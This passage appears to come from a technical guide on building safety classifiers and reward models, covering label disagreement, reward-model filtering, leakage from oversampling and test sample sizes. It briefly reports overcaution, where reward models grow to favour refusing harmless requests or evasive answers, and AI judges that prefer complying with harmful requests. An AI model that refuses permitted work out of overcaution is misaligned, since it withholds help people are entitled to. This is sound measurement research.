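| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small. The team developed its categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, then three authors coded another 50 from each and reached moderate agreement. The 16% for safety probably represents between 8 and 16 pairs, and the true share in HelpSteer2 could easily be a few percent where the reported figure is zero. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference.

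If the 16% figure is right, removing all disputed pairs from MultiPref would delete roughly 600 disputes about safety refusals. We can't tell whether this would remove a larger share of the safety pairs than of pairs on other subjects, because the researchers didn't categorize the pairs that annotators agreed on.

According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2's developers left items with high disagreement out of the original public release of about 10,000 pairs.

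Filtering by agreement also changes the pairs' apparent strength of preference, by the same vote arithmetic that pushes harm labels towards 0% or 100%. Suppose 70% of annotators would rather see a refusal than an answer to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. If many pairs like this have three votes each, the result depends on how builders combine the votes:

| Training labels | Share favouring refusal | Reward gap | Refusals after training, β = 1 |
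|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 70% | 0.85 | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 1.29 | 78% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 92.7% | 2.54 | 93% |

The last column assumes that the language model chooses between one refusal and one answer, and initially gives each half the time. Keeping only pairs on which *n* annotators agree multiplies the ideal gap by *n*, so requiring five unanimous votes would widen it to 4.24. On a borderline question, the filter pushes the model further toward whichever response most annotators prefer, so it encourages over-refusal if most prefer refusing.

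Zhang and colleagues found that training on majority labels made reward models more decisive than training on every vote, which fits the first step of this arithmetic. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref both ways and measured the average probability that each model gave to its preferred response. On pairs where annotators agreed, it was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with every vote. On pairs that most annotators called ties, it was 0.66 with majority labels and 0.58 with every vote.

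However, using every vote didn't help the model identify disputes. The researchers tested whether a small reward gap indicated strong disagreement among annotators. AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for all the ordinary reward models, slightly worse than guessing. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 1.34 on strongly disputed ones. Agreed ties had a gap of 0.86, so the model treated disputes more like clear preferences than like ties.

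Even a perfect reward model couldn't distinguish every dispute from a tie if it gave each response only a single reward. If half of annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the ideal gap between the two rewards is zero, just as it is when everyone finds the responses equally good. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that gives each response an average reward and a variance, which is meant to be larger when people disagree about the response. It chose the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary models and raised AUROC for detecting disputes to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted the full distribution of ratings, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models could help builders find disputed safety prompts, but they would miss many.

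Removing disputed pairs may also help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as formatting. They call this finding under-studied and give no figures. Their annotators started with pairs that had an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded a pair if they couldn't decide which response was better.

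Deleting preference pairs on which annotators disagree makes sense for questions of fact. For safety disputes, deletion leaves the reward model without direct evidence of where the boundary lies. A developer with a written policy, such as refusing whenever any annotator considers an answer unsafe, can use the individual votes to relabel those pairs consistently. The original votes remain useful for measuring how many people would disagree with the policy.

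### Filtering with another reward model

Builders often have more preference pairs than people can check, so they use an existing reward model to look for wrong labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues audited five open preference datasets this way in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). In four of them, including UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, the reward model's ranking matched the dataset's for only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rankings matched more often in the fifth dataset, which contains only code.

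The 20% to 30% of pairs on which it disagreed are not all errors. In tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people reviewed pairs that different reward models wanted to keep or reverse:

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with pairs it kept | People agreed with pairs it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model with 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model with 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
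| Model trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| That model combined with the project's best other model | 86% | 92% |

If builders had reversed every pair that the older 8-billion-parameter model ranked the other way, 43% of those reversals would have been wrong. The combined filter was much better, but people still disagreed with 14% of the pairs it kept.

The Skywork team started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators produced verified labels under a detailed protocol, and language models labelled further pairs using the human-labelled ones as examples. In the second stage, reward models and language models screened the millions of other pairs without human help. About 26 million pairs remained.

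In a test on an earlier version of the data, a reward model's average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original pairs, 79.0 with filtering, and 83.0 when the team also reversed rejected pairs and put them back. A filter without human guidance reached only 74.2, so the gain depended heavily on the verified human labels.

Wang and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the data. They removed forum pairs if a large reward model scored the less popular answer higher, then trained new models on what remained:

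| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 84.9 | 73.5 | 76.3 |

RMB is another benchmark, with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers attribute the difference to StackExchange's stricter quality control compared with Quora's.

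Wang and colleagues also trained models on the pairs that the filter removed from StackExchange. These models were right on only 16% to 20% of RewardBench, so they had learned nearly the opposite preferences. The researchers conclude that the filter mainly imposes its own preferences, and that builders should treat the conflicts as real human preferences instead of noise.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If all the forum votes were random, the filter would still remove exactly those pairs whose labels contradicted it, and a model trained on the removed pairs would learn the opposite of the filter's preferences. The result therefore can't show whether the voters or the filter were right. Asking people to review the removed pairs, as the Skywork team did, can help answer that question.

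A filter works like an extra annotator whose agreement is required. If its preferences within a group of similar pairs are independent of the human labels, removing disagreements adds its log-odds to theirs. Suppose that 1,000 pairs involve a new kind of dangerous request. Annotators prefer refusal in 900, but the filter doesn't recognise the danger and prefers compliance 80% of the time:

| Procedure | Pairs favouring refusal | Pairs favouring compliance | Reward gap for refusal |
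|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 2.20 |
| Remove pairs the filter disagrees with | 180 | 80 | 0.81 |
| Reverse those pairs | 200 | 800 | −1.39 |

Removing the pairs on which the filter and the annotators disagree weakens the human preference for refusal and leaves only 260 of the 1,000 examples. Reversing those pairs replaces the human preference with the filter's. If the filter shared the annotators' preference, removing the disagreements would instead double the gap to 4.39.

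Most of these studies don't show how their filter affected safety prompts. Djuhera and colleagues' main tests cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues test their filtering on benchmarks that include safety questions, but they report averages over all subjects. The human review in *Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't separate safety pairs either.

The Skywork paper allows one comparison, between a model trained on the 26 million surviving pairs and a model trained on those pairs plus rejected pairs with their order reversed. The second model was more accurate on RMB's harmlessness questions (86.6% versus 82.8%) and had a higher safety score on a newer version of RewardBench (97.3 versus 96.7). Adding the reversed pairs didn't make the model worse at judging safety on these tests, but the tests wouldn't detect worse performance on kinds of harm they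 leave out.

Processing mistakes can reverse preference pairs. If a script reads a rating of 1 as 10, it turns the worst response into the preferred one. Builders can look for these mistakes by comparing each overall rating with any written critique or more detailed ratings, without relying on another reward model's preferences.

### Safety pairs in the mix

Builders who combine datasets also decide what share of the pairs should be about safety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a rare comparison, though the team made it for another purpose. To compare public datasets, the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on each. Two of the datasets appear, from their names, to be the same mixture with and without safety pairs:

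| Benchmark | Without safety pairs | With safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 84.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| RM-Bench | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| RMB | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| JudgeBench | 65.7 | 63.6 |

The first four benchmarks contain safety questions, and all four scores rose by at least three points. The other three test general preferences or correctness, and their scores rose or fell only slightly. Safety is one of four subjects in RM-Bench. If the subjects count equally and scores on the other three subjects didn't change, the safety score rose by about 36 points.

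The names also suggest that safety pairs made up about 2.5% of the larger mixture. Such a small share can apparently have a large effect. But one comparison with no repeated runs can't show what share is best, or whether the reward model also learned to score refusals too highly.

In one test of reward models trained on different datasets, the model trained only on safety pairs (Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons) had the lowest average score, 44.8. It matched people's general preferences only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

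A score of 42% suggests that the model learned a rule that tends to pick the wrong answer on ordinary prompts, perhaps a preference for cautious or evasive answers. It isn't good evidence that many of the labels are wrong, because random errors would make the model less decisive and pull its accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Training on safety data alone doesn't always have this effect, since a model trained on wildguardmix, a safety dataset, averaged 63.0.

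Liu, Ge and Zhu describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on all of HH-RLHF and averaged the models' score gaps between the two responses in each pair. Many of the averages were close to zero. Small gaps could come from wrong labels, real disagreement or near-ties, and the experiment doesn't separate harmlessness pairs from helpfulness pairs. Measuring label errors in the harmlessness data would require people to relabel a random sample under a clear policy.

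A dataset can include safety pairs and still produce a reward model that is weaker on safety. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models of two sizes on three datasets, and tested them on requests that only look harmful, where answering is right, and on truly harmful ones, where refusing is right. These are the percentages of pairs on which each model preferred the right response:

| Training data | Smaller model, harmless requests | Smaller model, harmful requests | Larger model, harmless requests | Larger model, harmful requests |
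|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 87.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 95.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| RLHFlow with safety pairs, 800,000 pairs | 91.1 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 88.7 |

Although the RLHFlow data is the mixture with safety pairs from the Skywork comparison, it gave the lowest accuracy on harmful requests at both model sizes. The safety pairs may not be the cause, because the three datasets also differ in size, prompts and annotators. Builders should report accuracy separately for harmful requests and for requests that only look harmful. In the table, the smaller model trained on HelpSteer2 almost always scored refusal higher on harmful requests, but it also did so on 12% of the requests that only looked harmful.

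### What happens to the trained language model

A change in the reward model can have a large or small effect on the language model. A small β makes even a modest gap in reward decisive, but the effect may be small if the language model rarely produces the response that the reward model wrongly prefers. Developers therefore have to test the trained language model itself to measure over-refusal or missed harm.

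The studies here mostly didn't measure safety. The AI judges in Liu, Ge and Zhu's experiment chose the more helpful response, so a model could have won by complying with a harmful request. The judges sometimes refused to evaluate offensive content, and the win rates exclude those cases. Chen and colleagues measured translation and summary quality. Liu and colleagues at Skywork used their reward models to train language models, but the four benchmarks they report for those language models measure general ability.

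One of those benchmarks, WildBench, uses an AI judge and may penalise caution. Zhang and colleagues picked the 50 WildBench prompts that their model rated most divisive and found that 21 involved a dispute between complying and refusing. In all 21, the judge preferred the response that complied. The 50 prompts are only 5% of the benchmark, so they can't explain a large rise in the overall score. Still, a higher score doesn't show that a model refuses when it should.

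AI judges can introduce a preference for compliance into training data. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge disputed pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts in which one response complied and the other refused. The judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both responses were refusals, it favoured those that offered another solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that just said the model couldn't comply. Using such a judge to settle split votes would probably produce a reward model that favours answering borderline requests.

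Wang and colleagues found the opposite shift. As they trained reward models on more StackExchange pairs, the models kept doing well on harmful requests but later got worse on harmless requests that looked harmful. They interpret this as growing caution and suggest that, for example, an answer about weapons in a game might contain knowledge that applies to real weapons. A language model trained on these rewards might refuse too often, but the researchers didn't test for this.

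## Testing whether a preprocessing step changed the classifier

To find out what a filter, a new class ratio or a batch of synthetic examples did to a classifier, builders can train it with and without that step and test both versions on the same items. Several of the comparisons in earlier sections changed two things at once or tested too few harmful items to rule out chance. This procedure avoids most such problems:

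1. Split the data into training and test sets before any resampling or generation. Keep all copies of an item, and all posts by one author, in the same set.
2. Change one preprocessing step and keep everything else the same, including the base model, the number of training updates and the test set.
3. Train each version several times with different random seeds.
4. Set each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.
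5. Compare recall for each category of harm, calibration, and the individual items whose verdict changed.
6. Check whether either version reacts to words that it should ignore.

### Why the split comes first

Suppose builders include every harmful post three times and then put a random 15% of the data in the test set. For a harmful post in the test set, the chance that the other two copies are also there is 0.15², or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, at least one copy is in the training set, so the classifier can label the test copy correctly by having memorized the post.

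Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-ran a published hate speech classifier whose developers had made this mistake by copying hateful tweets before the split. Its macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6 when they split first and copied only the training tweets. They calculate that the classifier would catch 38% of the hateful test tweets by memory alone, but this is too low. The 38% is the chance that a tweet has copies on both sides of the split, whereas a copy in the test set has another copy in training 98% of the time.

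Each synthetic example SMOTE creates lies close to a real one. If the real example goes into the test set and the synthetic one into the training set, the classifier trains on a near-copy of a test example, with the same label. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed the effect in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, using 10,000 points with random features and random labels, 10% of them positive. Because the labels were random, no classifier could predict them. AUROC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 when SMOTE was applied only to the training data, and 0.95 when it was applied before the split.

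They then re-ran 11 studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public dataset behind all 11 has 300 recordings, of which only 38 come from pregnancies that ended early. Four of the studies used SMOTE and reported AUROC:

| Classifier | Published | Re-run, SMOTE before the split | Re-run, SMOTE after the split | Re-run, no SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
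| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The re-runs came close to the published figures only when they included the mistake. Vandewiele and colleagues had to rebuild the features from the studies' descriptions, but small differences in features are very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.35 or more.

Readers can sometimes detect the mistake without re-running anything. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes ways to check whether published scores are possible for the stated dataset. For example, a recall of 0.96 over 38 early births is impossible, because 36 correct predictions give 0.95 and 37 give 0.97. Checking scores averaged over several test sets takes a longer calculation.

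Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the bias on 15 datasets of medical image features. Oversampling before the split inflated AUROC by up to 0.34. It also made the Brier score look better by up to 0.18, so a calibration test on the same data would not reveal the problem. Undersampling before the split inflated AUROC by at most 0.04, because it creates no copies.

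The inflation grew by roughly 0.10 for each unit increase in the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. None of the 15 datasets had a ratio above 4, but with 99 safe examples for every harmful one, oversampling before the split might make almost any flexible classifier look nearly perfect. In a simulation with random labels, Demircioğlu got an AUROC of up to 0.90 when applying SMOTE before the split and about 0.5 when applying it after.

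Demircioğlu also checked 34 radiomics papers from 2023 and found that five had probably made the mistake. He cites the premature-birth work as evidence of a smaller inflation, 3% to 10%, but that range is the benefit Vandewiele and colleagues found from oversampling correctly. The inflation in their re-runs was 0.36 to 0.49.

The same rule applies to generated text. If a language model rewrites a real threat in five ways, all six versions belong on the same side of the split.

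### Authors, duplicates and whole datasets

A classifier can also learn to recognise authors. Arango and colleagues studied the Waseem tweets, where a few accounts wrote most of the hateful examples. When they kept each author's tweets together in either the training set or the test set, the macro F1 of two published classifiers fell to 44 and 35. Part of the drop occurred because about half of the new test tweets were hateful, compared with a third of the full dataset. But recall, the percentage of hateful tweets a classifier catches, doesn't depend on that share, and it was only 15% and 4%.

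Holding out a whole dataset is a stricter test. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this with malicious prompts from 18 datasets. A classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and by about one point on another. Seven attempted remedies, including class balancing, did not close the gap. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes drops of between 2 and more than 30 points of macro F1 when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

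To measure how much duplicates contribute to a classifier's score, builders can follow the method in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers. The study scores each trained model on the official test set, on the same set with duplicates of training images removed, and on scans from elsewhere. The first score minus the second is the part that comes from duplicates. The paper warns that a difference near zero doesn't prove the benchmark is sound. The scans from elsewhere are needed because the remaining test images may still share other shortcuts with the training images.

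### Changing one thing at a time

A filter changes more than one thing. It removes particular examples, but it also leaves fewer examples overall and usually alters the class ratio. A third version of the training data, with the same number of harmful and safe examples removed at random, separates these effects:

| Training data | Harmful | Safe | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
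| Everything | 10,000 | 90,000 | |
| Random removal | 7,000 | 85,000 | the effect of less data and a new ratio |
| Filter | 7,000 | 85,000 | the effect of which examples the filter chose |

All three versions should train for the same number of updates. Otherwise the versions trained on smaller datasets also get fewer updates, which may have happened to the balanced version of TWGuard.

Training is partly random, so classifiers can differ even when preprocessing is the same. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) describes toxicity classifiers that share the same training data and design and differ only in their random seed, yet give conflicting verdicts on some posts. Builders can use this disagreement as a baseline when comparing classifiers trained with and without a preprocessing step. Training each version with five seeds gives ten pairs of classifiers within each version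 and 25 pairs across the two. If classifiers within a version disagree on 3% of test items and classifiers across versions disagree on 3.2%, the step changed few verdicts overall. If classifiers across versions disagree on 8%, the step probably caused most of those disagreements.

Builders should then read the items whose verdict changed, because a large change for one rare kind of harm can barely affect overall disagreement or overall recall.

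### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

A step that raises every score will increase recall at a fixed threshold, and often F1 too, without improving the ranking. Arango and colleagues' own remedy for author bias illustrates the difficulty. They limited each author to 250 tweets per class, added hateful tweets from a second dataset, retrained both classifiers and tested them on a third dataset. F1 on hateful tweets rose sharply, which they attribute to the better mix of authors. Their published figures also imply these false-positive rates:

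| Classifier | Training data | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | original | 13% | 4% | 21 |
| First | new mix | 64% | 58% | 53 |
| Second | original | 13% | 7% | 22 |
| Second | new mix | 87% | 68% | 62 |

About 42% of the test tweets are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 59. The first classifier now flags safe tweets almost as often as hateful ones. The second seems to have improved more, but both F1 scores rose mostly because the classifiers flag far more tweets. The new mix also raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%, which could have caused part of the increase in F1. Recall at the same false-positive rate would measure how much the ranking improved.

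Matching false-positive rates exactly may be impossible with a small test set. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic sequences, had 362 safe test sequences, so its false-positive rate could change only in steps of 0.28 percentage points. Three false alarms gave a rate of 0.83% and a recall of 71%, and four gave 1.10% and 72%. On a subset with 100 safe and 100 harmful sequences, recall was 63% with one false alarm, and the 95% interval ran from 45% to 98%. The interval is probably so wide because a single safe sequence sets the threshold and many sequences are closely related. To account for related sequences, the developers resampled whole families instead of single sequences. Builders can do the same with groups of similar messages.

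A preprocessing step can also shift scores for one source and not another. *Gate AI* (2026) publishes the single threshold it applies to all its test datasets, which it chose to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. It then calculates the threshold each dataset would need on its own to reach the same rate. If those thresholds differ widely, the single threshold doesn't suit every source.

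Even at similar false-positive rates, average recall can hide large differences between categories. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares Llama Guard, with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, with its own classifier at 3.7%:

| Kind of prompt | Llama Guard, recall | New classifier, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful requests | 97% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 29% | 60% |
| Instructions hidden in emails or documents | 27% | 53% |

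Either could have the higher average, depending on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

For the last step of the procedure, builders can use matched pairs, such as OpenAI's "I hate black people" and "I hate black cats". They can also run the classifier on random posts containing a chosen word, as Wiegand and colleagues did with "football". Deleting suspicious words is a weaker test. *When Benchmarks Lie* removed 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts, and AUROC fell by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated.

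### HateDay and what curated test sets hide

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on ordinary traffic, using 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Publicly available classifiers had a mean average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests, which are short examples written to probe known weaknesses.

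The gap has two causes, and average precision mixes them. One is that the random tweets may be harder to rank. The other is the lower base rate, which reduces average precision even if the ranking is equally good, as in the example of the ten messages. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that a classifier gives harmful items only four different scores, with a quarter of them at each. Precision at the four possible thresholds would be:

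| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, base rate 70% | Precision, base rate 30% | Precision, base rate 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% | 99% | 96% | 26% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 75% | 10% | 95% | 76% | 5% |
| 100% | 40% | 85% | 52% | 2% |
| Average precision | | 94% | 79% | 12% |

A drop from 94% to 12% can therefore occur with no change in the classifier's ability to separate harmful items from safe ones.

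The content of the data also seems to matter. On Spanish academic data, one open model had an average precision of 72.6%, compared with 50.9% for Perspective API. On random Spanish tweets, the open model had 8.2% and Perspective 34.1%. The base rate fell by the same amount for both models, so that alone probably doesn't explain why their order reversed. The open model may have learned patterns specific to academic datasets.

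Tonneau and colleagues found two differences in content that could contribute. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Political hate was also more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for most languages and countries. Classifiers did better where the academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but not where there was simply more academic data. These correlations are suggestive at best because they cover only 12 languages and countries.

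To separate the two causes, builders can report recall at the same false-positive rate on both the curated and random test sets. They can also give safe items in the curated set more weight, so that harmful items make up the same share as in live traffic.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculate how much content people would have to review:

share of traffic to review = recall × base rate / precision

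A preprocessing step's effect is easier to understand as a change in how many tweets people must review than as a change in average precision. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and a classifier has 80% recall and 5.6% precision, people would review 10% of all tweets. In HateDay, catching more than 80% of hate required reviewing at least 10% of tweets. Reviewing 1% caught only 20% to 40% of hate in most languages and countries.

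Even HateDay is too small to measure modest changes. It contains 430 hateful tweets from India but only 31 from Kenya. Perspective's average precision on English tweets was 10.1%, give or take 3.5 points, so a preprocessing step that raised it to 12% could easily go unnoticed.

### How many harmful items a test needs

Suppose a classifier catches all 30 of the hateful threats in a test set. If its true miss rate were 9.5%, it would still catch all 30 about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result on 30 items can't rule out a miss rate of almost 10%.

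Measuring a change takes more. If builders test two versions on separate random samples, the number of harmful items that each version needs is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × (*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two recalls. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, *n* is 196, and for a fall from 90% to 85%, it is about 680. At a base rate of 0.03%, finding 200 harmful items by random sampling requires labelling about 670,000 items for each version.

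Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of items needed, because only items on which the versions disagree affect the measured difference. Suppose 12% of all harmful items are caught only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. About 110 harmful items are then enough, instead of 400. With 100 harmful items, builders would expect 12 changes for the worse and two for the better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven among 14 changes would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

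Finding 110 harmful items at random would still require about 370,000 labels. Stratified sampling cuts the number much further, with labels weighted as in the earlier estimate of a platform's base rate. To compare two versions, builders can group items by which version flagged them. Suppose each version flags 100,000 of ten million items, and builders label 1,000 items from each of these groups:

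| Group | Items | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 90,000 | 25 | 2,250 |
| Only the old version flags | 10,000 | 30 | 300 |
| Only the new version flags | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |

The old version catches an estimated 2,550 harmful items and the new one 2,300, so the new version's recall is about 10% lower in relative terms. This estimate takes 3,000 labels. Builders don't need to label items that neither version flags, because both versions miss any harm there.

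They do need those labels to estimate recall itself. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged items might contain no harmful ones, yet the other 9.9 million could still include about 3,000 harmful ones. True recall could be anywhere from about 45% to nearly 100%.

*NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, used a related method to find rare examples. It ran ten models on 100 million random tweets and labelled 200 high-scoring tweets from each model. Half of the pooled tweets were hateful. Such a pool is useful for comparing what the models rank highly, but it overstates recall because it leaves out hate that every model scored low.

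Where harmful items already have labels, builders can test a classifier on all of them and on a sample of the safe ones. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) did this with police reports. It trained a classifier for incitement against an ethnic group on data from earlier years, then tested it on all 944 known cases from 2022 and 190,000 random reports of other crimes. The 944 cases give a fairly precise estimate of recall for incitement that the police recognised, but they can't show what the police missed.

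### OpenAI's audit of rare categories

Test results also depend on the test labels. In each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten items labelled undesired and ten scored above 0.5. Markov and colleagues then calculated the annotators' F1 on these items, treating the auditors' labels as correct. They preferred F1 to the simple rate of agreement because that rate means little when harm is rare. Separate scores for each category also showed them which annotators needed more training, and on what.

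Auditing ten items can reveal only large problems. If nine of ten "undesired" labels are right, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If all ten are right, up to a quarter of such labels could still be wrong. Combining ten rounds of audits with no errors found would lower that limit to about 3%, as long as the instructions and annotators stayed much the same.

The F1 also describes only the items in the audit. Auditors take ten items from each group whether the group contains 50 items or 50,000, and Markov and colleagues don't mention weighting the results by group size. Changing the model also affects which items score above 0.5, so the audit score can change even if the annotators work as before. To compare labels before and after a preprocessing step, auditors should check the same items both times, including some that the model scores low.

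### What a dataset report should disclose

Arango and colleagues asked dataset creators to disclose how many posts come from the same authors. The creators of one dataset had declined to share this information, partly for privacy reasons. But the share of harmful posts from the most prolific authors can be published without naming anyone. A useful report would cover:

- where the items came from, how builders selected them and, if known, each item's chance of selection;
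- who or what labelled them, under which version of the policy, and how often the labels disagreed;
- how many harmful and safe items each filter removed, by category;
- how many items are copies, and what share of the harmful ones came from the most prolific authors;
- how builders filled in missing values, labels and context;
- the base rate before resampling, the ratio used in training and any class weights;
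- which examples are synthetic, what generated them and how many of them are harmful;
- how builders split the data, and which steps came before the split;
- the number of harmful test items in each category, with the threshold, the false-positive rate and a margin of error for recall.
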